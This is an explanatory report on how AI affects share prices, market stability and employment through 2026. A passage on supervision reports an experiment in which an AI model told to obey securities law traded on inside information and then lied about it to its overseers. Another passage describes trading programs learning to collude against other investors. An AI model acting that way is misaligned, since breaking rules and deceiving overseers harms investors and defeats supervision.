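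At the end of January 2026, Anthropic released plug-ins that adapted Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, to fields such as law and finance. *Anthropic's Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had described them as a fairly minor update. Investors sold software shares around the world. StockStory's *8x8, SentinelOne, and BILL Shares Are Falling, What You Need To Know* (2026) puts the loss at about $285 billion, but gives the period as a single session in one place and 48 hours in another. The S&P software index lost around $1 trillion between 28 January and 10 February, according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic's latest products cause stock market slump as traditional SaaS offerings questioned* (2026).

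Investors were worried partly because many software companies charge per seat, meaning for each employee who uses the program. Suppose a firm pays for 1,000 seats in a customer database. If AI agents take over most record updates, the firm may need only 400. The software company would lose 60% of its revenue from that firm, even though the firm still depends on the database.

Many analysts thought the reaction was overdone. Nolan quotes the research firm Gartner, which called predictions of the death of business software "premature" because the plug-ins could do single tasks but not run a company's critical operations. Dan Ives of the investment firm Wedbush pointed out that large organisations can't switch to new tools overnight.

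The index kept falling anyway. It lost more than 33% between late October 2025 and April 2026, according to *软件股的AI焦虑又来了，Astra成了新变量* (Liu, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. It then rebounded when software companies reported good first-quarter results. StockStory reports that a widely held software fund rose 21% in May, its best month since 2001, and by early June had gained at least 40% from its April low. The fund was still about 11% below its peak, because an investment that loses a third of its value must gain half to recover. Some companies had hardly recovered. BILL, an accounting software maker, was still down about a third for the year.

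Share prices fell less after later models were released, and the models may not have caused the falls. On 9 June, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, StockStory reported that BILL and two other software companies had fallen about 3%. But BILL's shares had moved by more than 5% on 21 days in the previous year, so a 3% fall was not unusual. The US military also confirmed that day that it had lost a helicopter near Oman, which raised fears that its war with Iran would escalate.

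In September, software shares fell again after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, an agent that can fill in forms and update customer records by itself. On 8 September, Salesforce and Intuit fell about 4% and ServiceNow about 5%, while the software index lost 1.4%. Less than two weeks earlier, Salesforce had risen as much as 14% and Snowflake more than 20% in after-hours trading, because their results showed AI was bringing in revenue. Some investors who sold in September may simply have been taking profits.

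So far the results support the analysts more than the sellers. Liu reports that Salesforce's quarterly revenue rose 11% from a year earlier and Snowflake's product revenue rose 37%. ServiceNow has started charging for access by outside agents, which could replace some of the revenue it loses on seats. But the formula depends mostly on earnings far in the future, and a few good quarters can't show what these companies will earn in ten years.

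### Companies that depend on AI spending

Chipmakers and data-centre companies gain when AI developers spend more on computing, so their shares can fall when a model turns out to be cheap to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science, and DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for its o1-preview model. Investors reasoned that developers might need far fewer chips if good models were that cheap to train and run.

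Shares in Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, fell 17% on 27 January 2025. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) puts the loss in market value at roughly $590 billion. Investors took a week to react to the release of DeepSeek's R1 model, and by then DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US download chart.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares this episode with the July 2026 release of Kimi K3 by Moonshot AI, another Chinese company. Kimi K3 was also close to the best models of its time, but its cost advantage was much smaller. Moonshot charged about half as much per token as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Kimi K3 used so many tokens that running a standard set of tests cost only 29% less.

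| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Zhipu AI | not available | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | not available | −17.1% |

The American indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies suffered. DeepSeek's very low costs hurt the company that sells chips. Kimi K3 offered no such savings, and it mainly hurt Zhipu and MiniMax, Chinese developers that sell similar models and little else. Alibaba also develops models, but it depends on them less because it has shops and a cloud business.

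The fear about chips has so far proved wrong. Nvidia took in $82 billion in the three months to April 2026, up from $44 billion a year earlier, according to Taboga. Cheaper tokens led people to use far more of them, and agents need many tokens for each task.

Shares in these companies can also fall when AI progress looks likely to slow. On 14 September 2026, after AI executives called for a slowdown, Nvidia lost 3.4% and the memory-chip maker Micron 5.3%, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). The Nasdaq Composite, which includes many technology companies, lost only 0.6%.

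### The fall of autumn 2026

The Nasdaq reached a record on 6 October and then fell for most of the next six weeks. On 5 November it lost 5.5%, its largest one-day fall since April 2025. The Nasdaq 100, which covers the largest companies in the index, lost $2.5 trillion in value.

The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026) reports that after Democrats won the midterm elections, investors expected new limits on data centres. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put about 30% of the capacity planned for 2028 at risk. The article also mentions higher interest rates and doubts about whether AI spending would pay off. David Bahnsen, an investment manager quoted in Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Plunges 1,421 Points, Dow Slides 1,833 Points in Tech Rout*, blamed prices that had become "completely disconnected from reality".

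These explanations are compatible. The election may explain why shares fell that day, while high prices and borrowing made the fall larger. None of the explanations involves a new AI capability, although OpenAI released a specialised cybersecurity model the same day.

Another large fall came on 20 November, when Nvidia lost 14% even though it had just raised its revenue forecast. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had left in a scandal, and Reuters reported that day that regulators were examining the company's accounts. Anthropic had gone public the day before at $83 a share. Its shares reached $115.10 within hours, then closed on the 20th at about $88. From 6 October to 20 November, Nvidia fell 47.5%, the Nasdaq 17.9% and the S&P 500 11.6%, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026).

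Stocks soon recovered part of this loss. AP's *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover more* (2026) reported on 1 December that the S&P 500was within 5.3% of its record, helped by Huang's surprise return. Nvidia was still down about 34%. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq closed that day at 24,800, which was about 10% below its peak.

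Anthropic's own shares fell more than 4% after it announced its results on lattice cryptography, then recovered and rose 5.2%. Investors evidently found it hard to decide whether a model that can attack encryption makes its owner more or less valuable.

### Did the announcement cause the fall?

Several things tend to happen at once on days when share prices fall, though news reports usually name one cause. The effects of interest rates are especially hard to separate from those of AI because both enter the same formula for a company's value. If the discount rate rises from 9% to 10%, a company growing at 5% loses a fifth of its value, and one growing at 7% loses a third. Shares in technology companies, whose investors expect fast growth, therefore fall most on bad news about either interest rates or AI.

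The war with Iran probably also explains part of the fall in software shares, which people often attribute entirely to AI. The United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, and oil has since ranged from about $72 to $114 a barrel. Expensive oil feeds inflation, which pushes up interest rates. The software index reached its low in April, after the attack.

Researchers try to remove such influences with an event study. They estimate how strongly a share normally moves with the whole market, a number called beta, and then calculate the part of its movement that the market does not explain:

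abnormal return = share's return − beta × market's return

Suppose a software share with a beta of 1.2 falls 5% on a day when the market falls 2%. The market accounts for 2.4 points of the fall, which leaves an abnormal return of −2.6%. By itself, this is weak evidence that AI news moved the price. If the share's abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2 points, a return at least this low would occur on about one day in ten without any AI news. Averaging over many companies and announcements gives a more reliable estimate.

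The measured effect of an AI announcement on share prices can vary greatly with the days chosen. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) studied what happened after Anthropic promoted Claude as a way to modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that many banks still use. IBM, which earns money from such systems, had its steepest daily fall since 2000. The study compared eight such companies with seven large software and infrastructure firms. Over the three trading days centred on 24 February, the eight lost an average of 6.4% relative to the seven. Counting only from the 24th, they lost 0.9%.

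Nearly all of the fall thus came on the 23rd, the day before the study's event date. *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News* (2026) warns of this problem in general, because news articles often describe price moves that have already happened. DeepSeek presents the opposite problem, because the fall came a week after R1's release and a study of only the three days around the release would have missed it. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) starts measuring 15 days before each release, which helps capture any trading on leaks but also includes more price moves caused by unrelated news.

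Another weakness of the COBOL study is that its comparison group includes Salesforce and ServiceNow, which AI also threatens. If the same news pushed their shares down, the true effect on the eight companies was larger than 6.4%.

On average, AI model releases move share prices less than the famous episodes suggest. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, measured how closely each company's share price moved with growth in the use of AI models. Over the five days around a release by a leading developer, the shares that moved most closely with AI use outperformed those that moved least closely by 1.7%. After adjustment for other known patterns in share returns, the gap was 0.9%, and chance alone would produce a gap that large up to one time in ten. This average is better evidence than any single episode, because an unrelated event such as a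 war may coincide with one release but is very unlikely to coincide with all of them. The result suggests that a typical new model shifts a modest amount of value from some companies to others.

The most useful clue to why share prices dropped on a particular day is which companies fell. On 20 November, interest rates on government debt fell, which should have raised share prices, and most companies outside technology gained. Troise and Veiga (2026), in *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*, report that the food company General Mills rose 3.7%. Investors were therefore selling AI shares in particular. On 5 November, by contrast, all 11 sectors of the S&P 500 fell, so broader worries probably played a part.

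By this test, DeepSeek very likely caused most of Nvidia's fall in January 2025, because chip companies lost far more than anyone else. The evidence for Claude Cowork is also good, since the losses were concentrated in the kinds of business that the plug-ins addressed. The evidence is weak for Fable 5 and for Kimi K3's effect on the American indices. Taboga treats his figures as descriptive, because company results, a wider fall in chip shares and the Iran war all overlapped with Kimi K3's release.

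### When does a fall do harm?

A fall in share prices can be useful. If AI will take over much of what a software company sells, a high share price would encourage people to invest in a business that will shrink. Even when a price falls too far, part of the loss is a transfer from people who sell too cheaply to buyers who gain when the price recovers.

The recoveries suggest that investors often overreact, but they don't prove it. When Nvidia fell in January 2025, nobody knew how much computing people would want in 2026, so selling could have been reasonable even though the shares later recovered. The software rebound also followed new information in the companies' results, although StockStory attributes its last stage to small investors and to trading in options (contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price).

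Savers who have to sell when prices are down can lose money permanently. Someone about to retire with $240,000 in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 would have lost about $28,000 between 6 October and 20 November. She would have recovered more than half of that by 1 December if she kept her shares, but none of it if she had to sell them on 20 November to pay for a house or a hospital bill.

She would also have held more shares in AI companies than she may have realised. The S&P 500 weights each company by its market value, and the AI companies have become very large. If they made up 40% of an index and lost a quarter of their value while all other share prices stayed the same, the index would fall 10%. Something like this happened on 20 November, when the S&P 500 lost 3.7% although most shares outside technology rose.

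Debt is more dangerous than shareholder funding because it spreads losses to people who never chose to bet on AI. Suppose a company builds a $10 billion data centre with $2 billion from shareholders and $8 billion in loans. If the building and its chips end up worth only $7.5 billion, the shareholders lose their entire $2 billion and the lenders lose $500 million. If shareholders had paid for all of it, they would have borne the whole $2.5 billion loss.

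Technology companies used to pay for their data centres out of their earnings. *New AI Models Launch as Nasdaq Plunges 5.52%* (Voss, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle invested $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, $14 billion more than their operations brought in. A year earlier they had $143.5 billion left over. They have raised about $326 billion this year by selling shares and bonds, three times as much as the year before. Voss takes these figures from other outlets. The largest of these companies could probably survive a long slump.

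Smaller companies are in more trouble. CoreWeave, which rents out computing for AI, has borrowed heavily, and its shares fell by at least half between 6 October and 5 November. It would now have to sell at least twice as many shares to raise the same amount. The price of insuring its debt against default reached a record on 5 November, at about 12.7% of the debt per year. If lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default, that price corresponds to about a 21% chance of default per year. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers of the insurance also charge for taking the risk.

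A fall in share prices can then bring about part of what investors feared. Companies that can't borrow cancel data centres, so chipmakers sell less and their shares fall further. Countries that supply the chips suffer too. South Korea's exports more than doubled in the year to November 2026, largely because of chips, so a halt to data centre construction would cost Korea real income as well as market value.

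Andrew Bailey warned the G20 in August that borrowing could make a market fall worse. In October, according to Voss, the International Monetary Fund counted about $650 billion of debt and $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue in just 14 AI financing deals. Such promises tie the companies' finances together. For example, a data-centre owner may borrow against a developer's promise to rent computing for ten years. If the developer then can't pay, the owner may struggle to repay its bank.

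The autumn of 2026 partially tested these warnings. Shares fell sharply and credit became more expensive for the weakest borrowers, but there was no general financial crisis, and the S&P 500 recovered most of its loss within two weeks. A longer fall would be a harder test, because companies that can wait two weeks for new loans may not be able to wait two years. Supervisors can find out which banks and pension funds have lent to data centres, and make sure those lenders could survive if the tenants stopped paying. They shouldn't try to set Nvidia's share price, because they can't know what it should be.

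## Could AI be used to exploit markets, or make trading less stable?

News that will move a share price is valuable to anyone who learns it before other investors. AI makes such news easier to steal and to fake. Some employees of AI developers also know such news in advance, because their companies' releases move prices. Trading can also become unstable without anyone cheating, if many firms' software reacts to the same event in the same way.

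### Trading on stolen news

Listed companies often send their results to a newswire, a firm that distributes announcements to investors and the press. According to eSecurity Planet's *32 Charged with $100 Million Hack of Newswire Services*, hackers broke into three newswires between February 2010 and August 2015 and stole hundreds of earnings announcements before publication. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC (2015), charged two Ukrainian hackers and 30 other people who allegedly traded on the announcements, and put their profits at more than $100 million.

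The hackers allegedly recruited traders with a video of what they could steal, and sometimes took a share of the profits. On 1 May 2013, a newswire received a company's announcement of lowered forecasts and released it 36 minutes later. Traders began betting against the company's shares ten minutes after the newswire received the announcement, and made $511,000.

Criminal prosecutors put the profits at only about $30 million, but Compliance Week's *Prosecutors announce latest guilty plea* explains that the SEC's case covered a much wider network of traders. Orrick's *Traders Who Allegedly Profited from Hacked News Releases Settle With SEC* (2015) reports that two of the SEC's defendants, who had allegedly made $25 million, soon settled for $30 million.

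AI would mainly reduce the work of the two hackers. An agent can look for a way into the newswire, and a model can read hundreds of announcements in seconds and pick those most likely to move a price, which helps when there are only 36 minutes to trade. More gangs could therefore attempt such a scheme. But AI does much less to help them open brokerage accounts or hide their trades, and the SEC credited its analysis of suspicious trading patterns with exposing the ring. Even so, others have tried similar schemes. In 2023, an American jury convicted the Russian businessman Vladislav Klyushin over one that made about $93 million.

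AI hacking could also expose a gap in American securities law, which punishes deception. In *SEC v. Dorozhko* (2009), a federal appeals court held that a hacker who lies about his identity to get information is engaging in deception, but suggested that one who exploits a software flaw may only be committing theft. The newswire hackers allegedly posed as employees and customers. An AI agent that found a software flaw might not need to pose as anyone. The break-in would still be a crime, but the SEC might find it harder to recover the profits.

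### Betting on a model's release

People who work for an AI developer can learn valuable secrets without hacking. The best-documented suspicions of trading on such secrets involve prediction markets, where people buy contracts that pay out if an event happens. In December 2025, a few accounts on the site Polymarket bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and The Information reported that four of the accounts together made over $13,000. The owners may have worked at OpenAI or just been lucky.

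OpenAI fired an employee for using its confidential information to trade on prediction markets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes Wired. The company did not name the person or describe the trades.

A case at Google involved much more money. In May 2026, federal prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, with using confidential search data to bet on which people would top the company's "Year in Search" rankings. *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) alleges that he risked about $2.75 million in seven weeks and made about $1.2 million. The search data had nothing to do with AI models. But *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (OPB, 2026) reports Google's statement that the tool he used was available to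 all its employees, so many of them could have placed the same bets.

Shares offer larger profits than prediction markets, and the law on them is clearer. American employees may not trade their own company's shares on important unpublished information, or use their employer's secrets to trade another company's shares if that breaches a duty to the employer. In 2024, a jury found Matthew Panuwat, a biotech executive, liable for buying options in a similar company after he learned that his own was about to be taken over. An engineer who bets against a software company because she knows what her employer's next model can do is probably breaking the same rule.

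An AI developer that itself bet against software shares the day before a release might not break any insider-trading rule in the United States. American insider-trading law mostly punishes people who misuse information that belongs to someone else, and a developer's release plans are its own. European law is broader, because it restricts anyone who knowingly holds inside information.

The law is less certain for prediction markets. Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026) explains that to prove wire fraud, prosecutors must show that the secret was the employer's property. In 2025, an appeals court ruled that a business secret counts as property only if it has commercial value to the company. Commodities fraud does not require the secret to be property, but the bet must legally be a swap, a type of financial contract. Sidley doubts that bets on Google's search rankings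 qualify as swaps, because the results mainly affect Google. A bet on the release of a major AI model would probably fit the definition more easily, since a release can move the share prices of many companies.

When Anthropic went public in November 2026, its employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, according to Dina's (2026) *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. The Standard's *Anthropic mulls mandatory employee stock trading plans after IPO* reports that in July the company was considering requiring all of them to use preset plans to sell shares. Such plans fix the schedule in advance, so an employee can't rush to sell after a new model disappoints, but they would not stop anyone from betting against another company's shares.

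Exchanges themselves are trying to find insiders. Kalshi, the leading US-based prediction market, checks suspicious bettors against social media and employment records. It opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and more than that in the first three months of 2026, according to *'Survival is at stake'* (ABC News, 2026). From 29 January 2027, a rule from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American futures regulator, will also require exchanges to collect traders' identities, according to *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026). That should help the regulator notice when an AI developer's employees bet on the company's releases, but not when they bet through a friend or on an offshore site.

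### False news

Traders were faking news long before AI. Danielsson recounts that in 1814, a man in uniform arrived at an inn in Dover with false news that Napoleon was dead, and prices in London rose until the hoax was exposed.

In the best-known AI example, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter on 22 May 2023. The S&P 500 fell by about 0.3%, then recovered within minutes once officials said there had been no explosion. A simpler hoax caused a larger fall in April 2013, when hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and reported explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 fell by about 0.9% before recovering just as quickly. The hackers needed only one sentence of text because people trusted the account. AI's ability to break into trusted accounts may therefore be more dangerous than its ability to make convincing pictures.

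The effect of a false report also depends on its timing. In April 2025, when American tariffs had already caused a steep fall in share prices, a false headline about a 90-day pause in the tariffs added more than $2 trillion to the value of American shares in about ten minutes. AI is not known to have been involved. Share prices fell back once the truth came out, though people who traded during those minutes may have lost money permanently. A false report that a bank is failing could do more lasting harm by setting off a real run on deposits.

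### When many firms use the same model

Economists call it herding when investors copy one another. Investors can also make the same trades without copying anyone, if they all use the same AI model and get the same recommendation from it. Danielsson calls this dependence on a few models a monoculture, and thinks most financial institutions are likely to end up in one.

Suppose 20 funds each own $1 billion of the same stock, and each has a 10% chance of selling it all after a piece of bad news. On average they will sell $2 billion, whether they decide independently or all follow the same AI model. If they decide independently, they will sell more than $5 billion only about 1% of the time, but if they follow the same model, they will sell all $20 billion at once 10% of the time. A shared model can therefore make a crash much more likely without changing the average amount sold.

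Different models can also start acting alike. Danielsson describes how one bank's software might withdraw money from a market and move the price, triggering other banks' software to withdraw too. If the programs learn from what happens next, they can in effect train one another. The outcome could also be good, because the programs might learn to buy when prices fall too far, but he expects a monoculture to make the bad outcome more likely. He also warns that a model is least reliable in a crisis, because crises are rare and provide few examples to learn from.

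Rodríguez Fernández cites an International Monetary Fund finding that AI-run exchange-traded funds (funds whose shares trade like a company's) bought and sold more than other funds, especially in the market panic of March 2020. But heavy trading does not show that the funds were all selling the same things. Two funds that use the same model may also give it different instructions or own different shares.

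### Algorithms that learn not to compete

Trading programs might also learn to cooperate at other investors' expense. Suppose two traders know that a share priced at $100 is worth $110, and that every thousand shares they buy will raise the price by $1. If they compete, each buys about 3,300 shares, the price rises to about $106.70, and each makes about $11,100. If they buy only 2,500 each, the price rises to $105 and each makes $12,500. But if one buys 2,500, the other can make about $14,100 by buying 3,750, so human traders would normally need some kind of agreement to keep both from buying more.

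*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tested whether trading programs need an agreement to collude. In the simulated market, a few informed traders know what an asset is worth, other people trade for unrelated reasons, and a market maker sets the price. Each informed trader was a reinforcement-learning program, which tries different order sizes and gradually favours those that have earned the most. The programs could not communicate and were not told to cooperate, but they still learned to trade less aggressively than competitors would, and made higher profits as a result.

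They did so through two mechanisms. When few other people were trading at random, the programs learned to treat a price that moved further than it should have as a sign that someone had probably bought too much. They responded by trading aggressively for a while. Because this response would make an oversized order unprofitable, the programs kept their orders small.

This mechanism breaks down when there is a lot of random trading, which can hide cheating. The programs still held back in that case, but because of a flaw in how they learned, which the researchers call "artificial stupidity". A program that lost money on a large order through bad luck would rate that choice lower and stop trying it, so it never found out that large orders were usually profitable. A program that had been lucky with an order would keep repeating it until the average result corrected the mistake. The lasting effect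 of bad luck was therefore strongest for large orders, because their results varied most.

Both mechanisms hurt the whole market. When informed traders hold back, the price doesn't move as far towards the asset's real value, as in the $105 example, so other investors have a less accurate price to rely on.

Real markets are harder to exploit in this way. The simulation had only a few traders, which used similar programs and learned over very many rounds in a market whose rules never changed. At one round a second, a million rounds would take about two months of stock market hours, and by then competitors and conditions would have changed. In a real market, another trader who noticed that prices were moving too little could also enter and take the profit.

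However, language models may not need so much practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language models set prices for competing firms, and the models quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. There is also evidence from a real market, though not a financial one. Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations that seemed to have adopted pricing software. In places with only two or three stations, profit margins rose only when all of them adopted it. Together, these results make collusion by trading software plausible, especially for assets that only a few firms trade, but they do not show that it is happening.

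If it did happen, regulators would struggle to punish it. Competition law normally requires an agreement and market manipulation law often requires intent, but these programs had neither.

### Do language models follow the crowd?

In laboratory markets, human traders often push an asset's price far above its real value and then sell in a panic. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (Henning and colleagues, 2025) ran such a market with language models in place of people. The models mostly traded close to the asset's real value and produced much smaller bubbles. Their strategies also varied less than human traders' strategies do.

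Hansen and Lee (2025), in the Federal Reserve paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested AI models for herding. Each model received a private clue about an asset's value and could see what earlier traders had done. The models relied on their own clue more than people do, but the researchers could get them to follow the crowd by telling them to maximise profit in situations where following was profitable. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025), models told to act as particular kinds of investor also followed their instructions, even when they lost money, and the simulated market could produce bubbles.

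These experiments suggest that, by default, language models are more likely to dampen a bubble than to feed it. But a hedge fund will tell its models to make money, which could change how they behave. The experiments are also weak evidence against the danger of a monoculture, because copies of a model can all ignore the crowd and still make the same mistake. The finding that models differ less than people do makes that danger more likely.

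### The flash crash of May 2010

Automated selling can lead to more automated selling, even when the software is simple. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an American fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. If others traded 10,000 contracts in a minute, the program would try to sell 900, and if a panic doubled their trading to 20,000, it would try to sell 1,800.

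High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts at first, then tried to sell them and were soon trading contracts back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to the joint report by the SEC and the CFTC. The fund's program responded to this activity by selling faster, as if the market could absorb more. It finished in 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours.

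During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index was at one point down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%. A few shares sold for a cent each. Kirilenko and colleagues (2017) found that high-frequency traders behaved much as they had on the previous days, so software that is harmless on a normal day can make a fall worse without malfunctioning. The British trader Navinder Sarao later pleaded guilty to spoofing, or placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, and American authorities say he contributed to the crash.

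The fall in the futures market ended after the exchange's computers automatically paused trading for five seconds. The pause was long enough to break the loop and let buyers return, though too short for people to work out what had happened. Since then, American regulators have introduced pauses for individual shares and tightened the rules for the whole market. If the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, trading normally stops for 15 minutes, as it did four times in March 2020.

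Halts can also backfire, because investors may rush to sell before one begins. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and abandoned them within a week, after they twice closed the market for the day. A halt gives traders time to reconsider, but it would help less if they all ask the same model what to do, because they may all return with the same orders.

### What automated trading has improved

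On most days, automated trading benefits ordinary investors. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) studied a change in 2003 that made algorithmic trading easier on the New York Stock Exchange. They could compare two groups of shares because the exchange introduced the change for some before others. More algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, especially for large companies. If that gap shrinks from four cents to two, someone who buys 1,000 shares and later sells them saves $20.

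Investors lose some of this benefit to races between fast traders, which Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) estimated cost about 50 cents for every $10,000 traded on the London Stock Exchange. The benefits still appear larger, and banning automated trading to prevent a rare crash would make every trade more expensive. But the better evidence of benefit comes from ordinary conditions, so it is a poor guide to whether the programs will keep buying in a panic.

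### What regulators can see

Regulators can see trades much better than the reasons for them. The SEC can trace orders for American shares through a central database. If 20 funds sell within the same minute, the SEC can identify them, but the orders do not show whether the funds used the same model or read the same news.

In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of British financial firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, often because another company had made it. American bank regulators revised their guidance on models in April 2026 and left out generative AI and agents, according to Rodríguez Fernández. Banks must still manage their risks, but the guidance no longer covers how to do so for these systems. European rules are stricter and require firms to test trading algorithms and be able to cancel all their orders at once.

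Even an honest firm could give supervisors false information. Danielsson cites an experiment in which researchers told an AI model to obey securities law and maximise profits. The model traded on inside information and then lied about it to its overseers. A supervisor who relies on reports written by such a model could miss the offence. Supervisors who use the same models as the banks may also have the same blind spots, and could mistake agreement between the models for confirmation.

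A modest first step would be to require large trading firms to record which model and version they use and what instructions they give it. These records would show in advance how many firms depend on the same model and help investigators explain a crash afterwards, though they would not predict one.

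## Is AI disrupting the labour market, and could it do so suddenly?

AI has probably made it harder for young Americans to get a first office job, but by December 2026 it had not caused mass unemployment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) puts the US unemployment rate at 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, although forecasters had expected them to add 90,000. Unemployment can stay low while hiring is weak, because people who already have jobs keep them.

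### From a capability to a job

Most jobs combine several tasks. A junior accountant may enter invoices, check accounts and phone clients about missing receipts. If AI enters the invoices, the firm can employ fewer accountants, or keep the same number and give them more work. The choice depends largely on how much more accounting people buy when the price falls.

Suppose AI takes over 40% of the hours in an occupation, labour is the only cost, and competition forces firms to pass the whole saving on to customers. The price then falls by 40%, and employment stays the same only if customers buy 67% more. Economists measure this response by the elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If ε is constant, then

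employment after ÷ employment before = 0.6^(1 − ε)

Employment falls by 23% if the elasticity of demand (ε) is 0.5, stays the same if it is 1, and rises by 29% if it is 1.5. Demand for tax returns probably has a low elasticity, because people wouldn't need more of them if they were cheaper. Demand for software may have a high elasticity, because most organisations would like more programs than they can afford.

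This is why machines have often taken over part of an occupation without shrinking it. But the formula assumes that people still do the other 60% of the work. If an agent can do all the work, agents can meet extra demand without accountants. The past is therefore a weaker guide to the effects of AI that can do a whole job.

AI also creates tasks and changes existing jobs. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports a Danish survey from late 2024 in which about 17% of chatbot users whose employers promoted the tools had taken on new tasks because of them, such as checking a model's output. Even where employers did not promote chatbots, about 8% of users had done so. Fortune (2026) reports data from the consultancy PwC suggesting that American entry-level positions still exist but now require more skill. This is good for juniors who are hired, but it may exclude applicants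 without experience.

### How employment shrinks without layoffs

If an occupation has one million workers and 15% leave each year to retire, change careers or raise children, employers normally hire 150,000 replacements. If AI lets them replace only half of those who leave, they hire 75,000, and employment falls by 7.5% in a year. Nobody loses a job, but newcomers have half as many openings. Some of those who miss out will be unemployed, but others will stay at university or take work in a shop, so the unemployment rate may hardly move.

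The drop in hiring can also be temporary. If employers settle at 850,000 workers, they will need about 128,000 replacements a year, only 15% fewer than at the start. People who looked for work while hiring was low may still have missed their chance.

*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* (November 2026), a report by two research and training groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, argues that something like this is happening to American office work. It finds 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than there would be if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. The researchers write that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place" (quoted in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

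The fall of 700,000 is a more reliable figure than the 1.5 million. The larger figure is based on the uncertain assumption that office employment would have continued its pre-pandemic trend without AI. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

They also found that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021. The share hardly changed in the economy as a whole. The fall is fairly small, but it is better evidence about AI than the total, because interest rates affect every industry.

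RAISE US has a stake in the subject. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that it has more than $500 million to spend on education and training, and that its main partners include Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation. A training charity has reason to find that workers need training, and AI companies may welcome that finding because it implies that training can solve the problem.

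### The young workers in the payroll data

The best-known evidence that AI is reducing entry-level employment comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month at the same set of firms through June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many tasks in each a language model could help with, then divided the occupations into five groups.

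After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 is about 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by 6%.

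The whole difference came from hiring. Young workers in AI-exposed roles became less likely to leave or lose their jobs after 2022, the opposite of what one would expect if firms were replacing them with software. Pay hardly changed, though the data cover only base salaries.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of what people ask Claude to do. Some users hand over a whole task, while others work through it with the model. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users mainly hand tasks over, with no such pattern where they mostly work with the model. A general slump in office work would not obviously produce this difference, so it is probably the study's best evidence that AI is a cause.

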